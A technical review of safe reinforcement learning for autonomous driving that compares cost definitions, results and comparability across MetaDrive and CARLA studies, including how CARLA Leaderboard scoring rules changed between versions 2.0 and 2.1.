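*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a newer method, LSPC, with several older ones. LSPC first trains a network to generate actions resembling the safer ones in the recordings. A second stage, LSPC-O, searches for the highest reward within a restricted range of those actions. The table shows averages over the nine driving tasks, and its last column counts the tasks on which each method's average exceeded 1. The figures for copying all trips come from Liu and colleagues.

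| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, all trips | 0.42 | 2.06 | 9 |
| Behaviour cloning, safe trips only | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.42 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-learning | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 |
| LSPC-O | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0 |

A policy trained to copy every trip in the data reproduces the reckless driving in it. Copying only the trips that stayed within the limit lowers the cost but more than halves the reward. The Constrained Decision Transformer takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs and predicts actions to match them. It earns as much reward as copying every trip, at a much lower cost. FISOR treats safety as a hard constraint and is more cautious.

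Constraints Penalized Q-learning has the lowest cost in the table because it hardly drives. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of estimating future cost from recordings alone. If the estimate is too low, the penalty disappears and the agent takes risks, and if it is too high, the agent avoids acting at all. Small estimation errors matter less in ordinary offline learning, where agents don't pass or fail based on a cost limit.

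LSPC-O has the highest reward in that comparison and stays within the cost limit on all nine tasks. Its reward is 0.93 or 0.94 on the medium roads but only 0.50 to 0.54 on the hard ones. Since the method does not adapt to the limit, its normalised cost of 0.29 corresponds to an actual cost of about 5 per episode. That could be five brief collisions or half a second of speeding, depending on the missing cost formula.

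Whether a method passes also depends on which tasks are averaged. Behaviour cloning on safe trips has a normalised cost of 3.25 on the hard roads with sparse traffic and 0.40 or less on the other eight tasks. Liu and colleagues report two averages, both labelled MetaDrive. Their main results cover only three of the nine tasks, including the hard roads with sparse traffic, and the method fails with a cost of 1.20. Their full results cover all nine, and it passes with 0.58.

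These nine tasks have become a common test for offline methods. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates on all 38 DSRL tasks, including these nine. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses them, and describes their constraints as more realistic than those of the robot suites because they arise from interactions in traffic. That description fits collisions with other cars, but an agent can incur a speeding cost on an empty road, so that cost works much like the velocity limits on the robots in Safety-Gymnasium.

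### Agents that learn by driving

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports the best arrival rate. Its agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of each action, including the reward and the cost. The agent then practises on 15-step sequences generated by this model, with a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost. It can thus learn from many dangerous situations without entering them in the simulator. On MetaDrive, it receives a view from the driver's position as well as the usual list of numbers.

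The cost is 1 for a collision or for being off the road, as in *SafeRL-Kit*. After four million steps, Huang and colleagues' agent reached its destination in all ten test runs, with an average cost of 2.2. PPO with reward shaping did so in 72% of its runs, with a cost of 14.1. Huang and colleagues' agent stopped when traffic ahead was dense and moved on once it thinned out, which is sensible driving and not just a way to avoid the task.

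However, they trained and tested both agents on the same road and changed only the starting positions of the other cars, so an agent could memorize that road's bends and junctions. Ten runs are also few, since an agent that fails one trip in four would still complete all ten about 6% of the time. A cost of 2.2 at a 100% arrival rate also means that some successful trips included a collision or a departure from the road.

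*Safe CoR* (2024) combines imitation with constrained learning. Its cost rises by 1 for events such as collisions and leaving the road, and a combined score subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The learner draws on two expert policies, one trained with a loose cost limit of 0.5 to earn reward and the other with a strict limit of 0.001 to be safe. The learner's own limit is 0.02. If that is a total per episode, it allows one unsafe step in fifty episodes. If it is an average per step, it allows 20 in each test episode of 1,000 steps. The paper also sets the maximum speed to 30 km/h (printed as "30km/s") to make training stable. A car at that speed has more time to react than one at MetaDrive's usual maximum of 80 km/h and would do less damage in a crash, but the lesser damage does not lower the cost.

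*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) keeps the 80 km/h maximum and sets the other vehicles to an average of 30 km/h, so an ego vehicle at full speed closes on typical traffic at 50 km/h. The cost is 1 for a collision with a vehicle, cone, roadblock or warning sign, and the definition does not mention leaving the road. Swerving onto the verge to avoid a car would therefore incur no cost, whereas in SafeRL-Kit it would incur the same cost as the collision.

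Two other methods developed on MetaDrive change who is in control during training. In Expert Guided Policy Optimization, an already trained policy acts as a guardian, taking over from the learner in dangerous situations. In proxy value propagation, a person plays this guardian role, and the agent learns to prefer the person's actions to the ones the person overrode. The cost recorded in training partly measures the guardian's skill, because a learner about to crash incurs no cost if the guardian brakes in time. It is therefore not comparable to the training cost of an agent that drove alone. A fair comparison uses test trips without the guardian and reports how often the guardian had to intervene during training.

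In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) let episodes continue after the car collides or leaves the road. A car stranded off the road could therefore keep adding cost until the episode reaches 1,000 steps, whereas in the original task it would add at most 1. They set the cost limit at 25 and call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100.

Tetteh and Fleming gave PPO with a Lagrange multiplier a small extra reward from CLIP, a neural network that scored how well a picture matched a written description of safe driving. On their hardest setting, with seven road blocks and a traffic density of 0.35, this lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. Part of the gain may come from driving less. In 28.6% of the new agent's episodes, compared with 5.2% for the agent without CLIP, the cost was zero and the return was below 20, which under MetaDrive's default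 reward means about 20 metres of driving at most. Both agents drove badly, with average returns of −468 and −653, so penalties far outweighed what they earned by moving forward. Tetteh and Fleming also found a difference of 11.5 percentage points between two groups of agents trained with identical settings, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement.

### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the main versions of the task. A dash marks a setting that the study's account of the task leaves open.

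| Study | Events with a cost | Traffic | Speed rule | Cost limit | After a violation | Test roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Collisions, including with sidewalks and buildings | Baseline | None | 1 per episode | Continues after hitting a vehicle or object | New |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | Collisions, off road | Twice the baseline density | None | 0.1 discounted; 0.02 per step for Safety Layer | Continues | — |
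| Liu and colleagues | Collisions, off road, speeding | Three levels | Charge for speeding, threshold not given | 10, 20 and 40 per episode | — | — |
| Huang and colleagues | Collisions, off road | Random starting positions | None | — | — | Same road as in training |
| *Safe CoR* | Collisions, off road | — | Maximum of 30 km/h | 0.02 | — | — |
| Tetteh and Fleming | The simulator's own cost | Density 0.1, 0.2 or 0.35 | None | 25 per episode | Continues, even off the road | From the training pool |

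Comparisons within one study are the most reliable. SafeRL-Kit tested its five methods with the same roads, traffic and cost, although Safety Layer had its own limit. SafeDreamer and its PPO baseline drove the same road, so SafeDreamer's lower cost, 2.2 against 14.1, is good evidence that it drove that road more safely. This doesn't establish that SafeDreamer is safer than Feasible Actor-Critic, whose cost was 3.29. The two studies define cost identically, but Feasible Actor-Critic trained for a quarter as many steps, and the traffic and roads differed.

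Offline results can be compared between papers when both use the same DSRL tasks, the same three cost limits and the average over all nine tasks. LSPC-O's results can be compared with the baselines of Liu and colleagues on this basis. Results from a paper that uses a single limit of 10 cannot, unless the paper also gives the costs before normalisation. Normalised and actual costs should never appear in the same column. LSPC-O's normalised cost of 0.29 corresponds to an actual cost of about 5, which is higher than SafeDreamer's actual cost of 2.2. LSPC-O's cost may also include speeding, which SafeDreamer's does not.

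The measured cost depends heavily on the test settings. PPO with reward shaping, a baseline in both papers, had a cost of 3.33 in Li and colleagues' tests and 14.1 in SafeDreamer's. Percentage reductions from each paper's own baseline are also hard to compare, because a weak baseline inflates them, and Li and colleagues' shaped agents may have been weak. SafeDreamer lowered the cost by 84% relative to PPO with reward shaping, and Li and colleagues' SAC-Lag lowered it by 44% relative to SAC with reward shaping. Ranking the two methods would require running both on the same unseen roads with the same traffic, and reporting separate rates of collisions, road departures and speeding per kilometre driven.

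## The CARLA Leaderboard driving score

Results on MetaDrive are hard to compare because each team chose its own roads, traffic and cost functions. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, runs every entry on the same secret routes under the same rules and gives each a driving score from 0 to 100. The score depends on how heavily the organisers chose to penalise hitting a pedestrian compared with running a red light or abandoning the route halfway.

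### Routes, scenarios and the two parts of the score

A route is a trip through a simulated town, which each entry receives as a list of points up to 200 metres apart. There are 90 public routes for training, which average 8.67 km, and 20 for validation in a different town, Town13, which average 12.39 km (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*). Each route contains around 100 scenarios, which are staged traffic situations of 38 types. In one type, a construction site blocks the lane and the car has to pass it in the oncoming lane. In another, the car turns through dense traffic and meets a pedestrian during or just after the turn. Some scenarios also include cyclists. CARLA bases its scenarios on a typology from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

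Entries in the SENSORS track use cameras, lidar, radar and similar instruments. Entries in the MAP track also receive a detailed road map. Entries in either track may not read the positions of other road users directly from the simulator.

For each route, the Leaderboard calculates

driving score = 100 × R × P.

The score for each route is R times P. R is route completion, the percentage of the route's distance that the car covered. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as infractions accumulate. The overall score is the average of the route scores, which can differ greatly from average R times average P. For example, if an entry covers 10% of one route without infractions and finishes another with a P of 0.1, it scores 10 on both. Its overall score is therefore 10, although multiplying the two averages gives about 30.

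The CARLA Leaderboard driving score rates finished systems, which can learn by imitation or reinforcement, or follow hand-written rules. The Leaderboard calculates the score after the trip, sets no limit that an entry must meet, and ignores crashes during training. Training a CARLA agent under a cost limit therefore requires a separate cost signal.

Training signals can also include information that the driving score leaves out, such as collision damage. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists the reward from the original CARLA paper, which deducted for this damage, though with a weight of only 0.00002 on a damage scale from 0 to 1.

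### How infractions lower the penalty

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives each type of infraction a factor p and multiplies P by it every time that infraction occurs:

P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …,

where n is the number of infractions of each type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same formula with fewer types of infraction. Version 2.1, introduced in March 2025, adds the infractions up instead. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each type has a coefficient c, and

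P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …).

| Infraction | Factor p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
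| Driving too slowly, per quarter of the route | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst | 0.71 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A trip with one vehicle collision and one red light has a P of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 under version 2.0 and 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.48 under version 2.1. The first infraction on a trip lowers P by almost the same amount under both versions, but the results diverge as infractions accumulate.

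A scenario timeout occurs when a scenario has blocked the car for four minutes, after which the simulator clears the way and the trip continues. The minimum-speed rule compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic each time the car completes a quarter of the route, and the penalty grows the slower the car is relative to that traffic. Unlike the costs in Safety Gym and MetaDrive, both rules discourage an agent from avoiding collisions by hardly moving.

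Off-road driving has no fixed coefficient. Instead, the Leaderboard lowers P to cancel the progress made off the road, so a car that completes its route with 10% of the distance off the road scores about 90. Driving on a pavement brings no further penalty unless the car hits something there. In MetaDrive, leaving the road is a safety violation with the same default cost as a crash.

A route ends immediately if, for example, the car strays more than 30 metres from it, stands still for 180 simulated seconds or exceeds the total time allowed, or if there is a software error. The car keeps the score for the distance already covered but cannot add to it.

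A single crash can lead to several of these penalties. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos et al., 2026) attributes most scenario timeouts, blocked cars and off-road driving to an earlier collision from which the agent failed to recover. An agent with a low P may therefore have made fewer separate mistakes than its infraction count suggests.

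### Why stopping early raised scores

Under version 2.0, every infraction takes a fixed share of the whole score, including the part earned earlier in the trip. Suppose a driver would have k infractions over the full route, evenly spread and all with factor p. After a fraction R of the route, the driver has had kR of them, and the score is

100 · R · p^(kR).

R grows steadily with distance while p^(kR) shrinks exponentially. The slope of the score is 100 · p^(kR) · (1 − kR · ln(1/p)), which reaches zero at

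R = 1 / (k · ln(1/p)).

Driving past that point lowers the score. With four vehicle collisions per route, the best stopping point is 1/(4 × 0.511), or 49% of the route, where 0.511 is ln(1/0.6). Stopping there scores about 18, while finishing scores about 13. When the formula gives a value above 1, finishing is best. With vehicle collisions alone, this happens when there are fewer than about two per route. Real collisions come in whole numbers and cluster at difficult places, so individual trips may not follow this average curve.

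Zimmerlin's master's thesis, *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2024), derives the same result for a mixture of infractions. It combines them in a coefficient I, the average factor by which P is multiplied per kilometre. On the official test routes, which average 10.3 km, finishing gives a better score than stopping early only if I is above 0.907. If the only infractions were vehicle collisions, that would mean no more than one every 5.2 km. The thesis's own system had an estimated I of 0.43, so its best stopping distance was 1.18 km. Zimmerlin expected the test routes to have fewer scenarios than the validation routes and chose 1.5 km for the official entry. At that distance, the system set its target speed to zero and waited for the simulator to end the route.

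That system was TransFuser++, a neural network that imitates a rule-based driver that has access to the simulator's hidden information. On the Town13 validation routes, stopping after one kilometre raised its score from 0.70 to 4.81, even though the network drove no better and its route completion fell from 70% to 8%.

*CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which won the 2024 competition, also used this tactic. It is a camera-only system built from a model pretrained on images and text. On the official server, it scored 3.93 when it stopped after 1,300 metres, 4.49 after 1,800, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400. Some of this variation was noise, since three submissions at 2,100 metres scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. The car stopped only when its wheels were nearly straight, to avoid halting in the middle of a junction, where other vehicles could crash into it.

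Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that every good entry stopped early, deliberately or not, because none averaged more than 18.1% route completion. The conclusion is secure for CarLLaVA and TransFuser++, whose developers disclosed the tactic. It is weaker for the others, since a system that gets stuck also has low route completion. The organisers acknowledged the problem in their notice about version 2.1, writing that participants had begun searching for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving.

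### What the 2.1 rule fixed and what it gave up

Under version 2.1, the driver with four evenly spread vehicle collisions scores 100R/(1 + 2.8R), which gives about 21 for stopping at 49% of the route and about 26 for finishing. The score rises with R for any number of evenly spread infractions, so finishing always scores higher than stopping early. P is the reciprocal of a sum that grows linearly with infractions, although the organisers describe the new penalty itself as linear.

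A system that crashes often gains little score by finishing the route. In Koran and colleagues' measurements on the validation routes, TransFuser++ had 1.63 vehicle collisions and 0.20 pedestrian collisions per kilometre. If those rates stayed constant over an average route of 12.39 km, with no other infractions, the score would be about 5.2 after 40% of the route and 5.7 at the end. Driving the remaining 7.4 km would add less than half a point, which is smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same system.

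Stopping early can still give a higher score if the most dangerous part of the route lies ahead. A car that has covered 70% of a route without an infraction scores 70 if it stops. If it hits one vehicle while completing the route, it scores 59. The organisers' claim that early stopping no longer works therefore holds only if infractions are spread fairly evenly along the route, or if the agent doesn't know where the hard stretches are.

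The new rule also reduces the proportional effect of each further infraction. If a car hits five vehicles on a trip, P is 1/4.5, or 0.22. If it also hits a pedestrian, at any point in the trip, P is 1/5.5, or 0.18, which is 18% lower. Under version 2.0, hitting a pedestrian always halved P.

The number of points a completed route loses for one pedestrian collision depends on how many vehicles the car also hit, as the table shows.

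| Vehicle collisions on the route | Share lost in 2.0 | Points lost in 2.0 | Share lost in 2.1 | Points lost in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 30.0 | 37% | 21.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.9 | 18% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.002 | 6% | 0.4 |

The Leaderboard ranks entries by average points, so version 2.0's constant 50% penalty for hitting a pedestrian offered little protection on routes that had already gone badly, where few points were left to lose. Version 2.1 is more lenient than version 2.0 towards a fairly good driver who hits a pedestrian, and slightly stricter towards a very bad one. Under both rules, a driver who hits a pedestrian loses far fewer points on a route that already includes many crashes, although the harm to the pedestrian is no smaller.

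Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, the normalised driving score. It keeps the multiplication but uses the number of infractions per kilometre instead of the total. If infractions are evenly spread, the score rises linearly with distance. They also made every penalty factor harsher to keep scores in their old range. With this score, stopping after one kilometre lowered TransFuser++'s result from 5.02 to 0.98. For this reason, *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses the normalised score for the long validation routes.

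Counting infractions per kilometre also makes routes of different lengths comparable. Under version 2.1, a driver who hits one vehicle per kilometre and finishes the route scores 22 over 5 km but 12.5 over 10 km. The normalised score, with the original factors, is 60 on both. However, normalising also reduces the penalty for a single infraction on a long route. With the same factors, one pedestrian collision in 10 km lowers the score by only 7%.

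### Coefficients as exchange rates

Version 2.1 adds weighted infractions, so the ratio of two coefficients gives their relative penalties within a route. Hitting one pedestrian lowers the score as much as running 2.5 red lights or four stop signs, or hitting 1.4 vehicles. Under version 2.0, the equivalents were 1.9 red lights, 3.1 stop signs or 1.4 vehicles. The new rule therefore raised the penalty for hitting a pedestrian relative to breaking traffic rules, but barely changed it relative to hitting a vehicle.

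A car that finishes its route after hitting one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without an infraction and stops. The minimum-speed rule can lower the score even more. A car that finishes without hitting anything, but incurs the maximum penalty for driving too slowly in all four quarters of the route, has a P of 1/2.6 and scores 38, which is lower than the score of the car that hit a pedestrian at normal speed.

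The only justification on CARLA's evaluation page for the coefficients is that they reflect severity. The page cites no injury statistics, crash costs or survey of what people consider worse. The organisers appear to have converted the old factors. For one infraction to lower the score equally under both rules, the coefficient c must equal 1/p − 1, where p is the old factor. This gives 1.00, 0.67, 0.54, 0.43 and 0.25 for pedestrians, vehicles, static objects, red lights and stop signs, close to the published coefficients of 1.00, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25. The old factors date from version 1.0, whose page also mentions only severity.

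Researchers have nevertheless used these numbers to measure safety. *Safety2Drive* (2025) evaluates the safety of driving agents with the 2.1 formula and repeats the explanation that the coefficients depend on severity. Other researchers change the coefficients. Longest6, a set of long test routes, removes the stop-sign penalty by setting its factor to 1, according to *LangProp* (2024).

The order of the coefficients is sensible. It is also reasonable to penalise running a red light even when nobody is hurt, since it puts people at risk and a penalty based on contact would miss it. But a ratio of 2.5 between hitting a person and running a red light is hard to defend as an estimate of harm, because most red-light violations injure nobody and a collision with a pedestrian can kill.

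The coefficient is also the same at every speed, although injury risk curves show that impact speed matters greatly. It doesn't depend on fault either. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a pedestrian walking into a car that had already crashed and was standing still, and they count this as a pedestrian collision.

Reporting each type of infraction separately would let readers apply their own weights instead of relying on fixed ones. CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) did this for an early benchmark by listing the average distance driven between infractions of each type. In an unfamiliar town, its reinforcement learning agent drove 2.0 km per pedestrian collision and 0.12 km per collision with a car. The Leaderboard also outputs infractions per kilometre, but *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reported that researchers usually left these figures out of their papers because the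 Leaderboard was known to calculate them incorrectly.

### Leading scores by version

Scores from different versions of the Leaderboard are not comparable. Version 2.0 introduced harder scenarios than version 1.0, so *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) warns against comparing their scores. Version 2.1 kept the routes and scenarios of version 2.0, but its new formula raises scores overall, so the organisers also advise against comparing scores from those two versions.

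The best results on the secret test routes of version 2.0 come from the 2024 competition. In March 2026, Koran and colleagues still reported about 6.8 as the highest score any agent had achieved under that version.

| Version 2.0, secret test routes | Track | Route completion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarLLaVA | SENSORS | 18.1% | 6.87 |
| TransFuser++ | SENSORS | 11.3% | 5.18 |
| TransFuser++ | MAP | 11.8% | 5.56 |
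| Kyber-E2E | MAP | 8.5% | 3.47 |

CarLLaVA led TransFuser++ by 33% in the SENSORS track. Its driving score averaged 5.87 over three submissions with the same stopping distance, which would reduce the lead to 13%. Zimmerlin and colleagues also saw identical agents differ by more than a point between submissions, so the order of the top entries is uncertain.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists version 2.1 scores on the public validation routes on its page *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*. VLAAD-MIL is Koran and colleagues' version of TransFuser++ with an added network that estimates collision risk from video.

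| Version 2.1, Town13 validation routes | Route completion | Average P | Collisions per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAAD-MIL | 41.9% | 0.217 | 1.609 | 5.07 |
| TransFuser++ | 39.3% | 0.182 | 1.647 | 4.44 |

VLAAD-MIL's driving score was 14% higher, but its collision rate was only 2% lower. It also drove further (104 km compared with 98 km), so it had more collisions in total (about 168 compared with 161). The rest of the improvement came from higher route completion and a higher average P, which also depends on the types of infraction and how they are distributed among the routes. The collision rate is a more informative measure of harm than the driving score.

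These low scores do not mean that the task is impossible. PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver that TransFuser++ imitates, scored 40.2 on the validation routes under version 2.0 and completed 92% of the distance. Unlike competition entries, it can read the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. *LEAD* (2026) reports that TransFuser v6, a later relative of TransFuser++, more than doubled the best previous results on Town13 and scored 95 on Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark. Both results come from public benchmarks, not the official Leaderboard.

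A score of 95 looks far better than the official scores largely because Bench2Drive's 220 routes are only about 150 metres long, with one scenario each. TransFuser++ scored 84 there and about 5 on the Leaderboard. Its estimated I of 0.43 per kilometre would give a P of 0.43^0.15, or 0.88, over 150 metres, so a system could score in the 80s on short routes and still crash often on long ones. The system had also trained in Bench2Drive's test towns, which helped its score there.

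Published scores do not always follow the current rule. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) and Bench2Drive still multiply the old factors. Settings can also differ within one benchmark. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that Hydra-NeXt, a driving model, scored 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol and 65.89 under the CARLA protocol. Bench2Drive's protocol allows more time and reports slow driving separately, whereas CARLA's includes it in the driving score, so the eight-point difference could occur without any extra collisions.

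## Constrained reinforcement learning in CARLA

To train a CARLA agent under a cost limit, researchers have to define the cost using events that the simulator detects. Most researchers have instead subtracted a collision penalty from the reward.

### Signals without a shared cost

CARLA consists of a server, which calculates the physics and draws the town, and a client, which runs the agent. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists the sensors that users can attach to the car, including colour and depth cameras, lidar, radar, GPS and a camera that labels each pixel by object type. Users can also read the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The most useful signals for a cost function come from the collision detector, the lane-invasion detector (which registers when the car crosses a lane marking) and the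 state of the traffic lights.

MetaDrive returns a cost at every step, but CARLA researchers have no common cost function and write their own penalties. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies and tabulated what each one rewards or penalises. The table cites 72 studies that penalise collisions, nine that penalise leaving the road, seven that penalise infractions such as running a red light, and five that penalise lane invasions. A few also penalise near misses. One deducts reward when a pedestrian enters a buffer zone, and two do so when the time to a predicted collision becomes short.

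By a similar count, 58 studies end the episode at a collision, as MetaDrive's ordinary task does, so each episode can record at most one collision.

Explicit constraints are much rarer. The review by Delavari and colleagues does not count them separately, but it describes two studies that use a Lagrangian method. In one, Wang and colleagues train a network to estimate the risk of future cost and add a control barrier function, a condition that keeps the vehicle's motion within safe bounds. They also keep a collision penalty in the reward, so a constraint does not always replace reward shaping. In the other, Jia and colleagues add a Lagrangian term to TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Other studies in the review enforce safety with hand-written rules that override the agent.

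The review covers only IEEE and ACM papers, so it probably misses constrained work from machine learning conferences, and its count of two is a minimum. Even so, the gap between two and 72 is wide enough to show that reward shaping is the normal practice in CARLA.

### From a traffic rule to a cost

Many traffic rules depend on the order of events. A car in the middle of a junction may have entered on green or on red, and its present position does not show which. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to include such rules in the cost. Their method, PPO-LTL, uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". "Never collide" becomes G ¬collision, where ¬ means "not". The red-light rule could be written as

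G(red → (¬enter U green)).

In words, whenever the light is red, the car must not enter the junction until the light is green.

Software then converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Three states are enough to catch a car that breaks the red-light rule:

1. The automaton starts in a "clear" state. When the light turns red, it moves to "wait".
2. If the light turns green, it returns to "clear". If the car enters the junction first, it moves to "violated".
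3. The move to "violated" produces a cost.

The agent's observation includes the automaton's current state. In a CMDP, the cost can depend only on the current state and action, and the automaton's state provides information about past events that the car's position and speed do not.

Each rule has its own automaton and a fixed weight, and the cost at each step is the weighted sum of the violations. PPO then maximises reward minus these costs, with a Lagrange multiplier for each rule. Zhang and colleagues give safety-critical rules larger weights but do not report the values. Like the Leaderboard's coefficients, these weights set how much each violation counts relative to the others, so readers need them to interpret the total. Rules about reaching a goal add cost until the agent reaches it, so a car that waits safely short of its destination can have a higher cost than one that arrives.

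The formula is easy to get wrong. One of the paper's examples, G(intersection → F green), requires only that a green light eventually follow each entry into an intersection, so a driver who runs a red light satisfies the rule once the light turns green.

Zhang and colleagues tested constraints in CARLA on collisions, leaving the track, lane invasions, heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering, but not on red lights. An ordinary cost function could express most of these constraints, because a rule such as "never collide" can be checked without memory of earlier states. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what temporal logic adds.

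In their second environment, ZonesEnv, the rule does depend on order, because a robot must avoid blue zones until it has reached a green one. PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier earned the most reward but had a violation cost of 56.98, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the method's lack of memory. They don't report this cost for PPO-LTL. The two versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, slightly above plain PPO's 3.7%.

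The paper also proves a convergence theorem, but the theorem does not guarantee safety. The bound on constraint violations contains a term that grows with the largest violation possible under any policy, and further training does not shrink that term.

### Results in Town02

Zhang and colleagues ran the CARLA experiment in Town02, one of two simple towns that most CARLA studies use. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, with three random seeds. The agents received labelled images, data on their own motion and the state of the automata. The description of the setup does not state how many pedestrians or other vehicles were present, or mention a second town for testing.

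The stricter version, PPO-LTL-A, had a cost limit of 0.02, and PPO-LTL-B had a limit of 0.1. Among the baselines, PPO-Mask replaces an action that is about to cause danger with a fallback such as hard braking, and PPO-Shielding blocks actions that a safety model rules out. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two other safe reinforcement learning methods. Route completion is the fraction of the intended distance that the car covered. The paper gives no units for distance or speed.

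| Method | Collision rate | Route completion | Distance | Speed | Episode length | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 6.58 | 0.45 | 4,030 | 8.0 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 0.083 ± 0.111 | 6.37 | 0.07 | 9,460 | 7.3 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 0.027 ± 0.011 | 6.92 | 0.92 | 926 | 57.3 |
| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 2.38 | 1.06 | 1,338 | 38.0 |
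| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 18.87 | 10.63 | 93 | 164.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 7.78 | 0.96 | 6,616 | 103.0 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 5.96 | 3.57 | 703 | 154.3 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 12.79 | 1.48 | 4,859 | 10.0 |

None of these agents could drive a full route. The best covered less than a quarter of the intended distance, and plain PPO covered about 1%. The collision rate can be misleading without the other metrics. For example, TIRL-PPO's rate of 0.173 is almost the same as PPO-LTL-B's, but its speed was close to zero, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as frozen. PPO-LTL-B has the advantage because it covered about twice as much distance as TIRL-PPO.

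PPO-LTL-A's result is harder to interpret because its collision rate is the lowest, 45% below plain PPO's, but its number of collisions is the second highest. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates as violations divided by total steps. Dividing the collisions by the episode length gives 0.22 for PPO-LTL-A and 0.002 for PPO, which makes PPO-LTL-A's rate the higher of the two. The two columns may cover different amounts of driving, in which case the table does not include enough information to calculate collisions per distance.

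The 45% reduction is also uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds, the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could easily explain it. PPO-LTL-B's lead over PPO-Lagrangian in route completion is better supported, at 0.16 with a standard error of about 0.04.

It is unclear whether the constraint produced these results. PPO-LTL-A's average cost was 0.25, more than 12 times its limit if both figures use the same scale. PPO-LTL-B's cost of 0.08 was within its limit, but its final Lagrange multiplier was 0.00 to two decimal places, so by the end of training the cost had almost no influence on what the agent learned.

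Zhang and colleagues also tested 20 variants. Three of them bear directly on the method's value:

- Without the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, lower than PPO-LTL-B's. This agent completed only 0.9% of its route, so it had few chances to hit anything.
- With a cost limit of 0.05, between those of the two main versions, the collision rate was 0.273 and route completion was 2%. If the other settings were the same, performance does not change smoothly with the limit, as it should if the limit controlled the behaviour.
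- With a cost for collisions alone and a loose limit, the agent completed 27% of its route at a collision rate of 0.193. This is close to PPO-LTL-B without any temporal logic, although the standard deviation of its route completion was larger than the average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs several well-balanced rules to drive both safely and effectively. Removing each of three rules in turn left route completion at 3% or less. But the collision-only variant succeeded, and results differed widely between seeds, so it is unclear whether PPO-LTL-B's lead is due to the rules or to favourable runs.

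### Testing in dangerous scenarios

Ordinary driving in Town02 may contain few emergencies. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, built a CARLA test that consists almost entirely of them. It has eight scenario types, which, like the Leaderboard's, come from an NHTSA typology:

- an obstacle straight ahead
- an obstacle during a turn
- changing lanes
- passing another vehicle
- another vehicle running a red light
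- an unprotected left turn
- a right turn
- negotiating a crossing

Each type has ten routes, which differ in features such as the number of lanes and the surroundings.

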